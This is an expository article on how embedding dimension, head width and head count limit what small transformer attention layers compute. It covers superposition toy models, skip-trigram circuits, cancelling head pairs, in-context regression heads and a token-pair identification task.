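# Superposition and capacity in small transformers: how embedding dimension and head count limit what attention can compute

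## How an attention head computes, and what embedding width, head width and head count limit

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, digits) and uses a mechanism called attention to move information between positions. Nearly all current language models are transformers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, and three sizes largely determine what the layer can compute. The embedding dimension, d, is the length of the vector that represents each token inside the model. The head width, d_head, is the length of the shorter vectors each head works with. The head count, H, is the number of heads in the layer.

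Large language models have thousands of dimensions and dozens of heads per layer, and nobody can list the functions they can compute. For a model with two dimensions or two heads, it is often possible to determine exactly what it can compute. A construction (a set of weights chosen by hand) proves that a model of a given size can compute a function, and a lower bound proves that no smaller model can, whatever its weights. The small cases also matter to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts that people can understand, because researchers in that field usually analyse one head at a time and will therefore miss a computation that two heads perform only together.

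### From tokens to output scores

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrote the transformer's equations to show each head's role. An embedding matrix W_E first turns the token at position j into a vector x_j of d numbers. Information about the position is added either to this vector or inside the heads. The vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. An unembedding matrix W_U turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction.

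In between, each head multiplies the vectors by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, each with d_head rows and d columns. They produce a query q_i = W_Q x_i for the position that receives information, and a key k_j = W_K x_j and a value v_j = W_V x_j for every position that might supply it. The dot product of query and key is the attention score. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m)

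Most implementations divide the scores by √d_head beforehand, a factor that the learned weights can absorb. In a language model, the sum runs only over positions up to i, so that no token receives information from later ones. The head then multiplies each value by its attention weight and adds up the results, and an output matrix W_O maps the total back to d numbers.

For an attention-only model, which has no feed-forward layers, a single layer gives this formula for the logits at position i:

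logits_i = W_U x_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij · W_U W_O^h W_V^h x_j

The term W_U x_i depends only on the current token, so it can at best reproduce statistics about which token tends to follow which. Everything that depends on earlier tokens comes from the heads, whose contributions are added together. This sum is equivalent to the description often given in textbooks, where the heads' results are joined into one long vector and multiplied by one large matrix, because that matrix can be split into one block per head. The formula describes only part of a full language model. It leaves out layer normalisation and the feed-forward layers, and the latter hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

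### Two circuits of limited rank

The query and key matrices affect the result only through their product W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, and the output and value matrices only through W_OV = W_O W_V. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV circuit determines what it writes once it attends to a position. If we run the model once, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns frozen, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. The destination token therefore scales a source token's contribution but does not otherwise change it. Three-token patterns known as skip-trigrams, and some characteristic errors in them, follow from this separation between the circuits.

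Both circuits, W_QK and W_OV, are d × d matrices, but each is a product whose inner dimension is only d_head. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can read or write, and a product's rank cannot exceed its inner dimension, so each circuit has rank at most d_head. For example, W_V reads d_head directions of the residual stream, and anything in the remaining d − d_head directions never reaches the head's output. The small models that Elhage and colleagues trained typically had 12 heads of width 64, which makes d = 768. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a head's full table of how each attended token changes each logit has 2.5 billion entries but rank at most 64.

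Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) proved in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* that a head at least as wide as the sequence is long can produce any pattern of positive attention weights, provided that the token vectors are linearly independent. A narrower head cannot produce some patterns. Their counterexample has width 1 and two tokens, with embeddings 1 and 0. The token with embedding 0 has a query of 0, so all its scores are 0 and it must split its attention evenly, rather than 75 to 25 for example, whatever the query and key weights are.

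That example depends on an embedding of exactly zero, and the theorem concerns one fixed sequence. The theorem proves that a bottleneck exists, but not that it affects any pattern a model needs. For practical evidence, Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested BERT-large, a language model with d = 1,024 trained mostly on sequences of 128 tokens. Designers usually set d_head = d/H, so adding heads makes each one narrower. With 8 heads, the head width is 128, equal to the sequence length, and the model scores 90.89 on the question-answering test SQuAD. It scores 90.61 with 16 heads and 90.45 with 32. The drop is in the direction the theorem suggests, but it is less than half a point.

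### One weighted average per head

The softmax weights of a head are positive and sum to 1, so the head's output is a weighted average of the vectors W_OV x_j, and attending more to one token leaves less weight for the others. For example, two tokens with scores 2 and 0 get weights 0.88 and 0.12. Adding a third token with score 2 lowers the first token's weight to 0.47, even though its score hasn't changed.

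Averaging imposes two further restrictions. A head cannot switch off completely, because its attention weights must sum to 1, but it can come close by attending to a token for which the OV circuit writes almost nothing. The head also applies the same weights to all d_head coordinates of the value vectors, so a wider head carries more information about each token but still mixes the tokens in the same proportions in every coordinate.

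A second head has its own set of weights, which also sum to 1, and the layer adds the two averages. Head count is therefore a separate limit on what the layer can compute. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, write the output of a one-layer attention-only model as a sum of ratios, one per head, and prove that even unlimited embedding dimension and numerical precision cannot make up for missing heads.

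### Superposition: more features than dimensions

A model can represent features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in French", as directions in a space of d dimensions. At most d directions can be mutually perpendicular, but a network can store more than d features by using directions that are not all perpendicular. This is called superposition. It causes interference, which is the error that one stored feature introduces when a later part of the network reads another feature whose direction overlaps with it.

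The term owes its current use to a toy model from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The idea has older roots. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern notion to work on embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Goh, and ties it to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a mostly-zero vector from a small number of measurements. What the 2022 toy model added was a trained network in which anyone could see superposition happen. It compresses n feature values x into m < n numbers h and then tries to rebuild them:

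h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that stores feature i, b is a bias, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the model stores depends on sparsity. When every feature is always active, the model gives perpendicular directions to the two most important features and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four features, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

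The pentagon works because of the angles between its directions. Suppose one feature is active with value 1 and the directions have length 1. The reading is 1 along the feature's own direction, cos 72° = 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions, and cos 144° = −0.81 along the two far ones. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero and leaves the true one unchanged. A negative bias can remove the 0.31s, but it also lowers the true reading, so the model has to lengthen its directions to compensate. The correction is imperfect, because weights that remove the neighbours' readings and return 1 for a value of 1 return only 0.28 for a value of 0.5. Three features at 120° to one another avoid this problem, since all their overlaps are −0.5. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the ReLU then recovers any single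 active feature exactly.

The model can lose information when several features are active together. If all three features in the 120° arrangement have the same nonzero value, their contributions to h cancel, and h is the same as when no feature is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

The trade-off is easiest to calculate for two on-or-off features stored in one dimension, as +1 and −1. Suppose each is active independently with probability q. The ReLU readout fails only when both are active, so the expected squared error is 2q². Storing one feature perfectly and reading the other as always off gives an expected squared error of q. Sharing the dimension is therefore better whenever q is below one half, and far better when the features are rare.

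Elhage and colleagues also defined the fraction of a dimension that feature i occupies as D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)², where W_i is the feature's vector and Ŵ_i is that vector scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself gets 1, each of two features pointing in opposite directions gets 1/2, and each of five features arranged in a regular pentagon gets 2/5. The pentagon's five fractions add up to 2, the number of dimensions the features share. In a sweep of 3,200 toy models, *Spectral Superposition* (2026) found that these fractions add up to nearly the full number of hidden dimensions, so training in this setting leaves little space unused.

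The number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in d dimensions grows exponentially with d. But Shi and colleagues warn that sums of these directions may not be readable, even when the directions themselves are well separated. They cite a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues that, for a fixed error tolerance, a single linear readout needs a width that grows almost as fast as k² to handle any k features active at once. Attention creates this situation when a head spreads its weight over k tokens, because the head then writes a mixture of k vectors.

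### Tokens on a circle

Two dimensions can store any number of tokens in a way that lets each one be recovered. For example, n tokens can be spaced equally around a circle of radius 1, so that token t has the vector (cos 2πt/n, sin 2πt/n). To read a token back, we take the dot product of its vector with all n token vectors and choose the token that gives the largest result. This recovers the right token because a vector's dot product with itself is 1, while its dot product with any other vector on the circle is the cosine of the angle between them, which is less than 1.

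The margin by which the correct score exceeds the next highest shrinks as n grows. Here it equals 1 − cos(2π/n), or roughly 20/n² for large n. The last column of the table gives the factor by which a model would have to multiply all the scores for the softmax to assign 99% of the weight to the correct token.

| Tokens n | Margin | Factor for 99% weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 28 |
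| 100 | 0.002 | 2,680 |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 268,000 |

The same arithmetic applies to the unembedding and to attention. A head of width 2 can use the circle to make every token attend almost entirely to earlier copies of itself, for any vocabulary size, even though its QK circuit has rank 2. The rank limit constrains the table of scores as a whole, but does not by itself limit how many different tokens can have the highest score.

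Numerical precision sets the limit. At n = 50,000, the margin between the best and second-best scores is about 8 × 10⁻⁹. The standard 32-bit number format has steps of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ just below 1, so both scores round to the same number. A vector of d coordinates with p bits each can take at most 2^(pd) different values. With unlimited precision this limit disappears, so a claim about what d dimensions can hold means little without a stated precision or margin.

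The circle also works because no token lies inside it. Unless the output layer adds a separate bias for each token, a token whose output vector falls inside the shape spanned by the others (their convex hull) can never have the highest score, whatever the model computes beforehand. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched for such tokens in translation and language models with 256 to 1,024 dimensions. They found that these tokens occurred only in limited cases and were of little consequence.

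It is harder to identify tokens from their average than to identify a single token. Suppose four tokens lie on the circle at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and a head attends equally to two of them. The average is (0, 0) for both the first and third tokens and the second and fourth. The head's output is therefore the same for both pairs, and no later layer can recover from it which pair was there. The four pairs of neighbours can be distinguished because their averages, (½, ½), (−½, ½) and so on, are all different.

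The collision comes from the combination of even spacing and equal weights. Shifting one token slightly along the circle separates the two averages by a small distance. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 also separate them, giving (0.2, 0) for one pair and (0, 0.2) for the other. Pairs can therefore be read in two dimensions, but the arrangement with the best margin for single tokens fails completely for opposite pairs under equal weights.

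### Existence, training and use

The circle construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that a trained model uses them.

In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) show that training can fail to find weights that solve a task even when such weights exist. They prove that an output layer with only two dimensions can assign the most likely next token its correct probability, to any desired accuracy, for any vocabulary size. They then trained a transformer with 576 dimensions and 106 million non-embedding parameters on an artificial language in which every sequence is one symbol repeated. Weights that solve this task exist at every vocabulary size. Training went well with 1,024 symbols, but it became less reliable as the vocabulary grew towards 131,072 symbols, until no learning rate they tried worked properly. They explain that the training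 signal has one component per vocabulary item and has to pass backwards through only 576 dimensions. In several published language models, they found that this step removes 95 to 99% of the signal's size.

That explanation is open to some doubt because the training data stayed fixed at 41 million tokens, so each symbol also became rarer as the vocabulary grew, down to about 300 occurrences. A companion experiment held the data and vocabulary fixed and narrowed only the output layer of a model with 2 billion parameters. The widest version reached the narrowest one's final loss about 16 times faster. But a narrower output layer can also represent fewer distributions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect on training either. Whatever the cause, training on the repeated-symbol task still fell short of solutions that exist.

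Search engines are a second example, since many rank documents by the dot product of a query vector with document vectors, the same operation as an attention score. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how many dimensions the vectors need for every set of k documents out of n to be the top k for some query. If all vectors have length 1 and the chosen documents must score at least 2γ higher than the rest, at most (1 + 1/γ)^d sets can be the top k in d dimensions. For pairs out of 100 documents and a gap of 0.2, this requires at least 4 dimensions. When they optimized the vectors directly by gradient descent, without a language model, they needed more than 18.

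Weller and colleagues treat this optimisation as the best case for any real system. That is reasonable as a claim about training, but a failed search does not prove that more dimensions are needed. With documents on a plain circle, the top two for any query are always neighbours, so only 10 of the 45 pairs among 10 documents can be retrieved. Four dimensions are enough to retrieve every pair from any number of documents, if the margin can be tiny. One construction gives the document at angle t the vector (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t)/√2. For a pair at angles a and b, the expression −(1 − cos(t − a))(1 − cos(t − b)) is zero at a and b and negative everywhere else, and it expands into a constant plus a linear function of those four coordinates. Using that linear function as the query gives the documents at a and b the highest scores. Solutions for 100 documents therefore exist between 4 and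 18 dimensions, but gradient descent did not find them.

Very small models seem especially prone to this. Elhage and colleagues report that their toy model was much harder to train with two hidden dimensions than with three, and that they had to fit each model several times and keep the best run. The training objective also matters. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which a network with 50 neurons had to compute a simple function of each of 100 features. When trained on squared error, the network computed the function for half the features and ignored the rest, but the same architecture spread its neurons over all 100 when trained on higher powers of the error.

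Use is the hardest of the three to establish. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Hänni and colleagues that suitable random, untrained feed-forward layers allow a linear readout to recover whether any given pair of input features is active together. Finding such a readout in a trained model therefore does not show that the model computes the pair for a purpose, or that anything downstream depends on it. Showing that requires changing the feature inside the network and checking that the output changes as predicted. Similarly, an attention head in a trained language model can attend to the right token and still have little effect on the answer.

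## Skip-trigrams: two heads that cancel each other

A skip-trigram is a pattern of three tokens, written A … B → C. Token A occurs somewhere earlier in the text, B is the current token, and together they make C more or less likely to come next. For example, Elhage and colleagues found that in one-layer models an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" can raise the probability of "nes", which continues "Knesset", Israel's parliament. Within a single head, the QK circuit determines how strongly B attends to A, and the OV circuit determines how attending to A changes the logit of C.

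In 2021 Elhage and colleagues described every one-layer attention-only model in these terms. The direct term W_U x_i is a table of which token tends to follow which, and each head adds a table of skip-trigrams. Anyone can compute these tables from the weights without running the model. In one model, about 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, meaning they made an earlier token more likely to appear again. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the algorithm such models use is no longer a mystery, although the tables are far too large for a person to keep in mind.

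A skip-trigram's strength is the product of two numbers. One depends on A and B and the other on A and C, but neither depends on all three, which produces errors. Suppose a head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The tokens "in" and "at" both attend to "keep", and the OV circuit reads only "keep", so it writes the same thing in both cases. The head therefore also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues call these errors bugs and found them often. A model can avoid them by using a separate head for each phrase, if it has enough heads.

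### Four strings that no single token predicts

The tables give the attention score for each pair of tokens, but the attention weight also depends on every other token in the text, because the softmax makes the weights sum to 1. Elhage and colleagues mention this in a footnote. In 2023 Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built a task around this dependence. The language has only four strings, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and the model has to predict the last letter. The answer is T when A comes with C or B comes with D, and F otherwise. Knowing only one of the earlier letters leaves T and F equally likely.

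Skip-trigrams that only add their contributions cannot solve this task. Let a, b, c and d be the amounts by which each letter raises the logit of T relative to F when the current token is Q. The task requires a + c and b + d to be positive, and a + d and b + c to be negative. But both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, which cannot be both positive and negative. A constant contribution from Q does not help, because it changes both totals equally.

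Two heads can solve it. In the first head, Q gives B a very high attention score, C and D a score of zero, and A and Q itself a very low score. The head writes T when it attends to C, F when it attends to D, and nothing when it attends to B. If B is present, it takes nearly all the attention, so the head writes almost nothing. In the second head, A takes the attention instead, and the head writes F when it attends to C and T when it attends to D.

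| Input | First head | Second head | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C Q | attends to C, writes T | attends to A, writes nothing | T |
| A D Q | attends to D, writes F | attends to A, writes nothing | F |
| B C Q | attends to B, writes nothing | attends to C, writes F | F |
| B D Q | attends to B, writes nothing | attends to D, writes T | T |

Shlegeris set the high and low scores to plus and minus 100,000, but a gap of 10 is plenty, since it leaves a blocked token with less than 0.01% of the attention weight. One head is not enough, and the proof is in the section on parity.

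The letter B affects the first head's output even though the head writes nothing for it. Shlegeris suggested that, similarly, a head in a real language model that predicts related nouns in news articles might switch off in computer code by attending strongly to Python keywords and writing nothing. Someone who read the head's skip-trigrams from its weights would expect it to predict nouns in code too. Shlegeris concluded that nobody can understand even a one-layer model from its weights without considering the texts it processes.

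Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, replied that skip-trigrams compete for attention as proteins compete for a binding site. Each protein has some affinity for its partner, and a protein with higher affinity can block one with lower affinity. Affinities still describe proteins correctly, as long as one remembers the blocking. Olah had known that skip-trigrams compete, but had not realised that competition could produce this behaviour.

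The two agree on the mathematics. The weights determine the model's output for every text, so Olah is right that nothing is missing from them. But a list of skip-trigrams and their strengths is incomplete, because the strengths depend on the rest of the text. It is less clear how much this matters in trained language models. Shlegeris mentions an informal check in which bigrams and skip-trigrams described such a model only moderately well.

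### Many skip-trigrams with the same first token

*Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of informal notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, returns to the "keep … in" problem. Adam Jermyn, Olah and Tom Henighan trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams with the same first token but different endings occurred more often than chance. The researchers call such a set OV-incoherent, because an OV circuit that reads only the first token cannot determine which ending to write.

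When the set contained more skip-trigrams than the model had heads, the trained model spread each one over at least two heads. Jermyn and colleagues concluded that the model had stored the skip-trigrams in superposition across its heads, as the 2022 toy model stored features across its dimensions. They also introduced the idea of an attention feature, a relation between two positions that a combination of heads can carry.

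*Gated Attention Blocks*, a follow-up project from a summer 2023 research programme, explains how two heads might hold three such skip-trigrams, 0 … 1 → 4, 0 … 2 → 5 and 0 … 3 → 6, where each number names a token. Suppose that on attending to token 0, the first head adds 2, −2 and 1.5 to the logits of 4, 5 and 6, and the second head adds −2, 2 and 1.5 to the same logits. If token 1 attends to token 0 only through the first head, 4 gets the highest logit. If token 2 attends only through the second head, 5 does. If token 3 attends through both, the contributions to 4 and 5 cancel, and 6 has the highest logit, at 3.

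In principle this scheme works for any number of skip-trigrams. Each token gives token 0 one attention weight in each head, and these two weights are the coordinates of a point. The points can lie on a quarter of a circle. If the two heads write to each answer in proportion to the coordinates of that answer's point, the right answer always has the highest logit, for the same reason that tokens on a circle can be told apart. As in that case, the margin shrinks as the points get closer together. This would be superposition in the full sense, with many attention features in two heads and interference between neighbours.

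Anthropic's researchers did not yet know which algorithm their models used. Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah described a simpler two-head model that used a different algorithm. One head, which we can call the predicting head, always attends from the current token to itself. It writes the answer that would be right if token 0 had appeared earlier, so token 1 raises the logit of 4 and token 2 raises the logit of 5. The other head, the cancelling head, attends to token 0 whenever it is present and writes nothing. If token 0 is absent, the cancelling head attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of the predicting head's output.

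| Text | Predicting head | Cancelling head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 … 1 | +10 on 4 | nothing | +10 on 4 |
| 0 … 2 | +10 on 5 | nothing | +10 on 5 |
| … 1, without 0 | +10 on 4 | −10 on 4 | 0 everywhere |
| … 2, without 0 | +10 on 5 | −10 on 5 | 0 everywhere |

The value of 10 is arbitrary. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, it gives the right answer a probability of 99.96% when token 0 is present. When token 0 is absent, all logits are equal and each token gets 10%, which is the best prediction for a random next token. The softmax never gives a token an attention weight of exactly 0 or 1, so a small error remains. If token 0 scores 10 points above the current token, the cancelling head removes less than 0.001 from the correct logit.

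A single head cannot do the same. When token 0 is absent, the head must leave all logits equal after token 1 and after token 2, so it cannot write anything useful from either token. When token 0 is present, the only useful output comes from token 0, and that output favours the same answer after token 1 as after token 2.

The algorithm needs only two heads for any number of skip-trigrams, and its margin does not shrink as more are added, but the heads must get wider. If each of n tokens raises only the logit of its own answer, the OV circuit has rank n, so the head must have width n. Narrower heads could arrange the answers on a circle, but the margins would be smaller. In the quarter-circle scheme, by contrast, each head reads only token 0, so an OV circuit of rank 1 is enough, but the margin falls with every skip-trigram added.

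These toy models need two heads partly because their token embeddings and unembeddings are trivial. The predicting head uses only the current token, so in a sufficiently wide model with learned embeddings, the direct term W_U x_i could make the same prediction, and one cancelling head would be enough.

Neither head contains the skip-trigram 0 … 1 → 4 in the sense of the 2021 tables. The predicting head does not attend to token 0, and the cancelling head attends to it but writes nothing. Token 0 acts only by drawing attention away from the current token, as B does in the four-string task.

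After this finding, Conerly and colleagues wrote that they were no longer certain "attention head superposition" was the best description of their example, at least in the strict sense of features as directions in activation space, but they did not elaborate. Greenspan and Wynroe (2023), in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, attribute this doubt to the heads' clean division of labour. They interpret the model as building a complex feature out of two simpler ones rather than laying one feature over another. The algorithm supports this reading, because adding more skip-trigrams creates no interference between them.

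In trained models, however, Conerly and colleagues note that the two heads divide the skip-trigrams between them, rather than one specialising in predicting and the other in cancelling. Each head presumably predicts for its own share and cancels for the other's. The label may have been wrong, but there is, if anything, more reason to heed the practical warning from May that studying a single head in isolation can mislead.

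*Gated Attention Blocks* provides a second set of trained models, including one in which four heads had to learn five skip-trigrams with the same first token. The researchers counted a skip-trigram as belonging to one head if the right answer kept the highest logit no matter which other heads they removed. Four of the five passed this test, and the fifth needed all four heads. But the predicting head in Anthropic's July algorithm would pass too, since its answer keeps the highest logit when the cancelling head is removed. The test identifies the head that supplies the answer but doesn't show how the model checks that token 0 is present, so the four passing results are compatible with that algorithm.

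The researchers then trained an eight-head replacement layer to reproduce the original layer's output, with a penalty whenever several heads carried information between the same two positions. Each skip-trigram ended up in a single head. The researchers did not thoroughly compare the replacement layer with an ordinary eight-head layer, so the extra heads may partly explain this result.

Some evidence suggests that heads also share skip-trigrams in a model that nobody designed for the purpose. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) examines a small transformer whose second layer copies labels using skip-trigrams. It handles 12,800 classes with only eight heads of width 8. On average, the heads' attention to the correct token levels off at about 0.8, and the effects of different heads are not additive. This suggests that intermediate attention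 weights carry information, as they do in the quarter-circle scheme, but the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

### Five attention features compressed into two heads

In Anthropic's January 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn, Olah and Conerly described a model that better fits the word "superposition". They chose five attention features in advance and trained a model with two heads to imitate them, rather than training it on a token task and then looking for features.

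Each feature k has an OV circuit O_k, which is random but fixed, and an attention pattern A_k, which changes with every sample. Both are highly sparse, meaning that most of their entries are zero. The input X is a residual stream of random numbers, with one row per token. The target is the combined output of all five features, with negative values set to zero:

target = ReLU(Σ_k A_k X O_k)

The model receives the five patterns and learns a matrix M with two rows and five columns. Head h uses the mixed pattern Σ_k M_hk A_k and the mixed OV circuit Σ_k M_hk O_k, so the same matrix compresses both. Multiplying this out gives

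output = ReLU(Σ_k Σ_l G_kl A_k X O_l),  G = MᵀM

The entry G_kl is the dot product of columns k and l of M. The terms with k = l are the five features the model should reproduce, and the terms with k ≠ l are interference, in which one feature's attention pattern moves another feature's information. The 2022 toy model contains the same kind of product, WᵀW, which explains why the two models can behave alike. With five columns in two dimensions, a model that keeps all five features must have some interference.

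Each column of M holds one feature's weights in the two heads, so it can also be plotted as a point in the plane. When the researchers plotted the five points, the arrangement strongly resembled the regular shapes in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. The May 2023 experiment had suggested this resemblance but not established it.

The researchers saw signs of superposition when the OV circuits were sparse, but tended not to when they were dense. They give no reason, but the equation suggests one. If only feature k is active and the OV circuits are sparse, the interference mostly falls on output coordinates where feature k writes nothing. The target there is zero, so the ReLU removes any negative interference. With dense circuits, the interference falls on coordinates that already hold feature k's output, and the ReLU cannot separate the two.

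The design also makes superposition easier than it would be in a transformer. The model is given its attention patterns instead of computing them with queries, keys and a softmax, and M can contain negative numbers, which a softmax never produces. The experiment shows that training produces superposition when a model can mix patterns freely, but it doesn't show that a QK circuit can produce the mixed patterns. Later researchers have still treated it as the standard demonstration. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) cites the five features in two heads as direct evidence. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues say that a toy model of this kind was part of the reason Anthropic made attention superposition a research priority.

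### Two regression tasks in three heads

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained a one-layer model with ordinary softmax attention to do linear regression from examples in its input, and found heads that share work. Each input contains 40 examples, where example ℓ has a vector x_ℓ of five numbers and a response y_ℓ = β · x_ℓ plus noise. The model must predict the response to a new vector x_q. The coefficients β change with every input, so the model cannot memorise them.

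After training, two numbers describe each head. The head gives example ℓ an attention weight proportional to exp(ω x_ℓ · x_q), and it multiplies the weighted average of the responses by μ. With two heads, ω is about 0.13 in one and −0.13 in the other, while μ is about 3.5 and −3.5. The positive head slightly favours examples that resemble x_q. The negative head slightly favours those that do not, and subtracts its result. Because ω is small, the approximation exp(z) ≈ 1 + z applies:

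positive head ≈ μ(ȳ + ωs)
negative head ≈ −μ(ȳ − ωs)
sum ≈ 2μωs

Here μ and ω are the positive head's values, ȳ is the mean response, and s is the average of y_ℓ (x_ℓ − x̄) · x_q over the examples, with x̄ the mean of the x_ℓ. The two heads cancel the mean response, which carries no information about x_q, and leave a prediction proportional to s. One step of gradient descent on the examples, with a step size of about 0.89, would give the same prediction. A single head cannot cancel the mean response. It learns a larger ω of about 0.52 and predicts less accurately, whereas three or four heads learn the same predictor as two.

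He et al. then gave the model two tasks at once. Each x_ℓ has six coordinates, with the first response depending on coordinates 1 to 4 and the second on coordinates 3 to 6. A model with four heads gives each task its own positive and negative head and ignores the coordinates irrelevant to that task. A model with two heads uses one pair for both tasks, so each prediction also includes irrelevant coordinates.

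With three heads, every head contributes to both tasks. One is positive for both, one is negative for both, and the third is negative for the first task and positive for the second. The model still approximates the predictor that four heads compute. The round numbers in the table satisfy the conditions He and colleagues derived, and the third head has the same signs as the trained one.

| Head | μ, task 1 | μ, task 2 | ω, coordinates 1–2 | ω, coordinates 3–4 | ω, coordinates 5–6 |
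|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Each column of μ sums to zero, so the mean response cancels in both tasks. To find how much a group of coordinates counts in a task, we multiply μ by ω in each head and add the products. For task 1 this gives 0 + 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 for coordinates 1–2, 1/3 + 2/3 + 0 = 1 for coordinates 3–4, and 1/3 + 0 − 1/3 = 0 for coordinates 5–6. For task 2 the totals are 0, 1 and 1. A real model would use smaller values of ω and correspondingly larger values of μ to keep the approximation accurate.

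Three heads are enough and two are not because μ must sum to zero. With two heads, this constraint makes the values of μ for one task a multiple of those for the other, so the six coordinates must have the same relative weights in both tasks. Three heads leave two independent choices, one for each task. By the same count, N tasks that depend on different coordinates need N + 1 heads rather than 2N, as long as ω stays small. He et al. tested only two tasks, but they expect heads to share work whenever the number of heads is between 2 and 2N.

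They call the three-head solution superposition because one head plays opposite roles in two tasks. But the two tasks fill the two available directions, so the model does not store more features than it has dimensions. The directions are not perpendicular, but the values of ω compensate exactly and leave no interference at this level of approximation. In this respect the model is closer to the cancelling heads of July 2023 than to the five compressed features of January 2024. The pattern also varied between repeated training runs, so the role of any one of the three heads depends partly on chance.

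## Identifying a pair of tokens with narrow heads

In Anthropic's skip-trigram experiments, the answer depended on one earlier token and the current token. Lauren Greenspan and Keith Wynroe fixed the current token and made the answer depend on two earlier tokens. Their task in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* uses a vocabulary of twelve tokens, numbered 0 to 11. Tokens 1 to 4 are signal, 5 to 11 are noise, and 0 marks where the model must answer. A signal sequence has exactly two signal tokens among the noise and ends in 0.

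The order of the two signal tokens does not matter, and the same token can occur twice, so there are six pairs of different tokens and four pairs of equal ones. Each of these ten pairs has its own arbitrary answer. For example, a 1 and a 4 might have the answer 3, and two 3s might have the answer 7. The other training sequences contain only noise and have a random next token, so there is nothing to learn from them.

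The model is a one-layer attention-only transformer without layer normalisation, in which every token has its own coordinate. The current token is always 0 when the model has to answer. If we ignore position, each head therefore has one fixed attention score for each signal token, and its attention depends only on how these scores compare.

### Two heads with opposite orders

With two heads of width 5, the trained model solves the task perfectly. Each head ranks the signal tokens and gives nearly all its attention to the highest-ranked one present. In the model that Greenspan and Wynroe plotted, the first head's order is 2, 3, 4, 1 and the second's is the reverse, 1, 4, 3, 2. The two heads therefore attend to different tokens when the sequence contains two different signal tokens. If both heads used the same order, the lower-ranked token would get almost no attention from either.

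The token a head attends to also gives information about the other token. If the first head attends to 3, the sequence contains no 2, because the head would have attended to the 2 instead. The OV circuit can therefore raise the logits of the answers for the pairs 3-3, 1-3 and 3-4 and leave out 2-3. The table lists the pairs that remain possible for each head.

| Token attended to | Pairs left for the first head | Pairs left for the second head |
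|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1-1 | 1-1, 1-2, 1-3, 1-4 |
| 2 | 2-2, 1-2, 2-3, 2-4 | 2-2 |
| 3 | 3-3, 1-3, 3-4 | 3-3, 2-3 |
| 4 | 4-4, 1-4 | 4-4, 2-4, 3-4 |

Suppose the sequence contains a 3 and a 4. The first head attends to 3 and raises the logits for 3-3, 1-3 and 3-4. The second attends to 4 and raises those for 4-4, 2-4 and 3-4. Only 3-4 gets a contribution from both heads, so it has the highest logit. The same holds for all ten pairs because the two heads' lists always have exactly one pair in common.

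Eliminating pairs in this way matters only when a token is repeated. If each head instead raised every pair containing the token it attends to, two different tokens would still give the right answer, because only the correct pair would be raised by both heads. But with two 3s, both heads would raise 3-3, 1-3, 2-3 and 3-4 equally. The trained heads follow the scheme only roughly, and one also raises a few answers that the table rules out.

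Opposite orders are also useful in hand-built constructions. *Transformer Heads Looking for Order* (2026) describes two heads that check whether a string of 0s and 1s is sorted, with all the 0s first. For a string of length n, the first head gives position i the score in − x_i n², where x_i is the digit there, and the second head gives it the negative of that score. The first head's highest score is at the last 0, and the second head's is at the first 1. The string is sorted if the last 0 comes immediately before the first 1. Strings of a single repeated digit need separate treatment. Negating a head's scores makes it find the bottom of an order instead of the top, and the pair task requires finding both.

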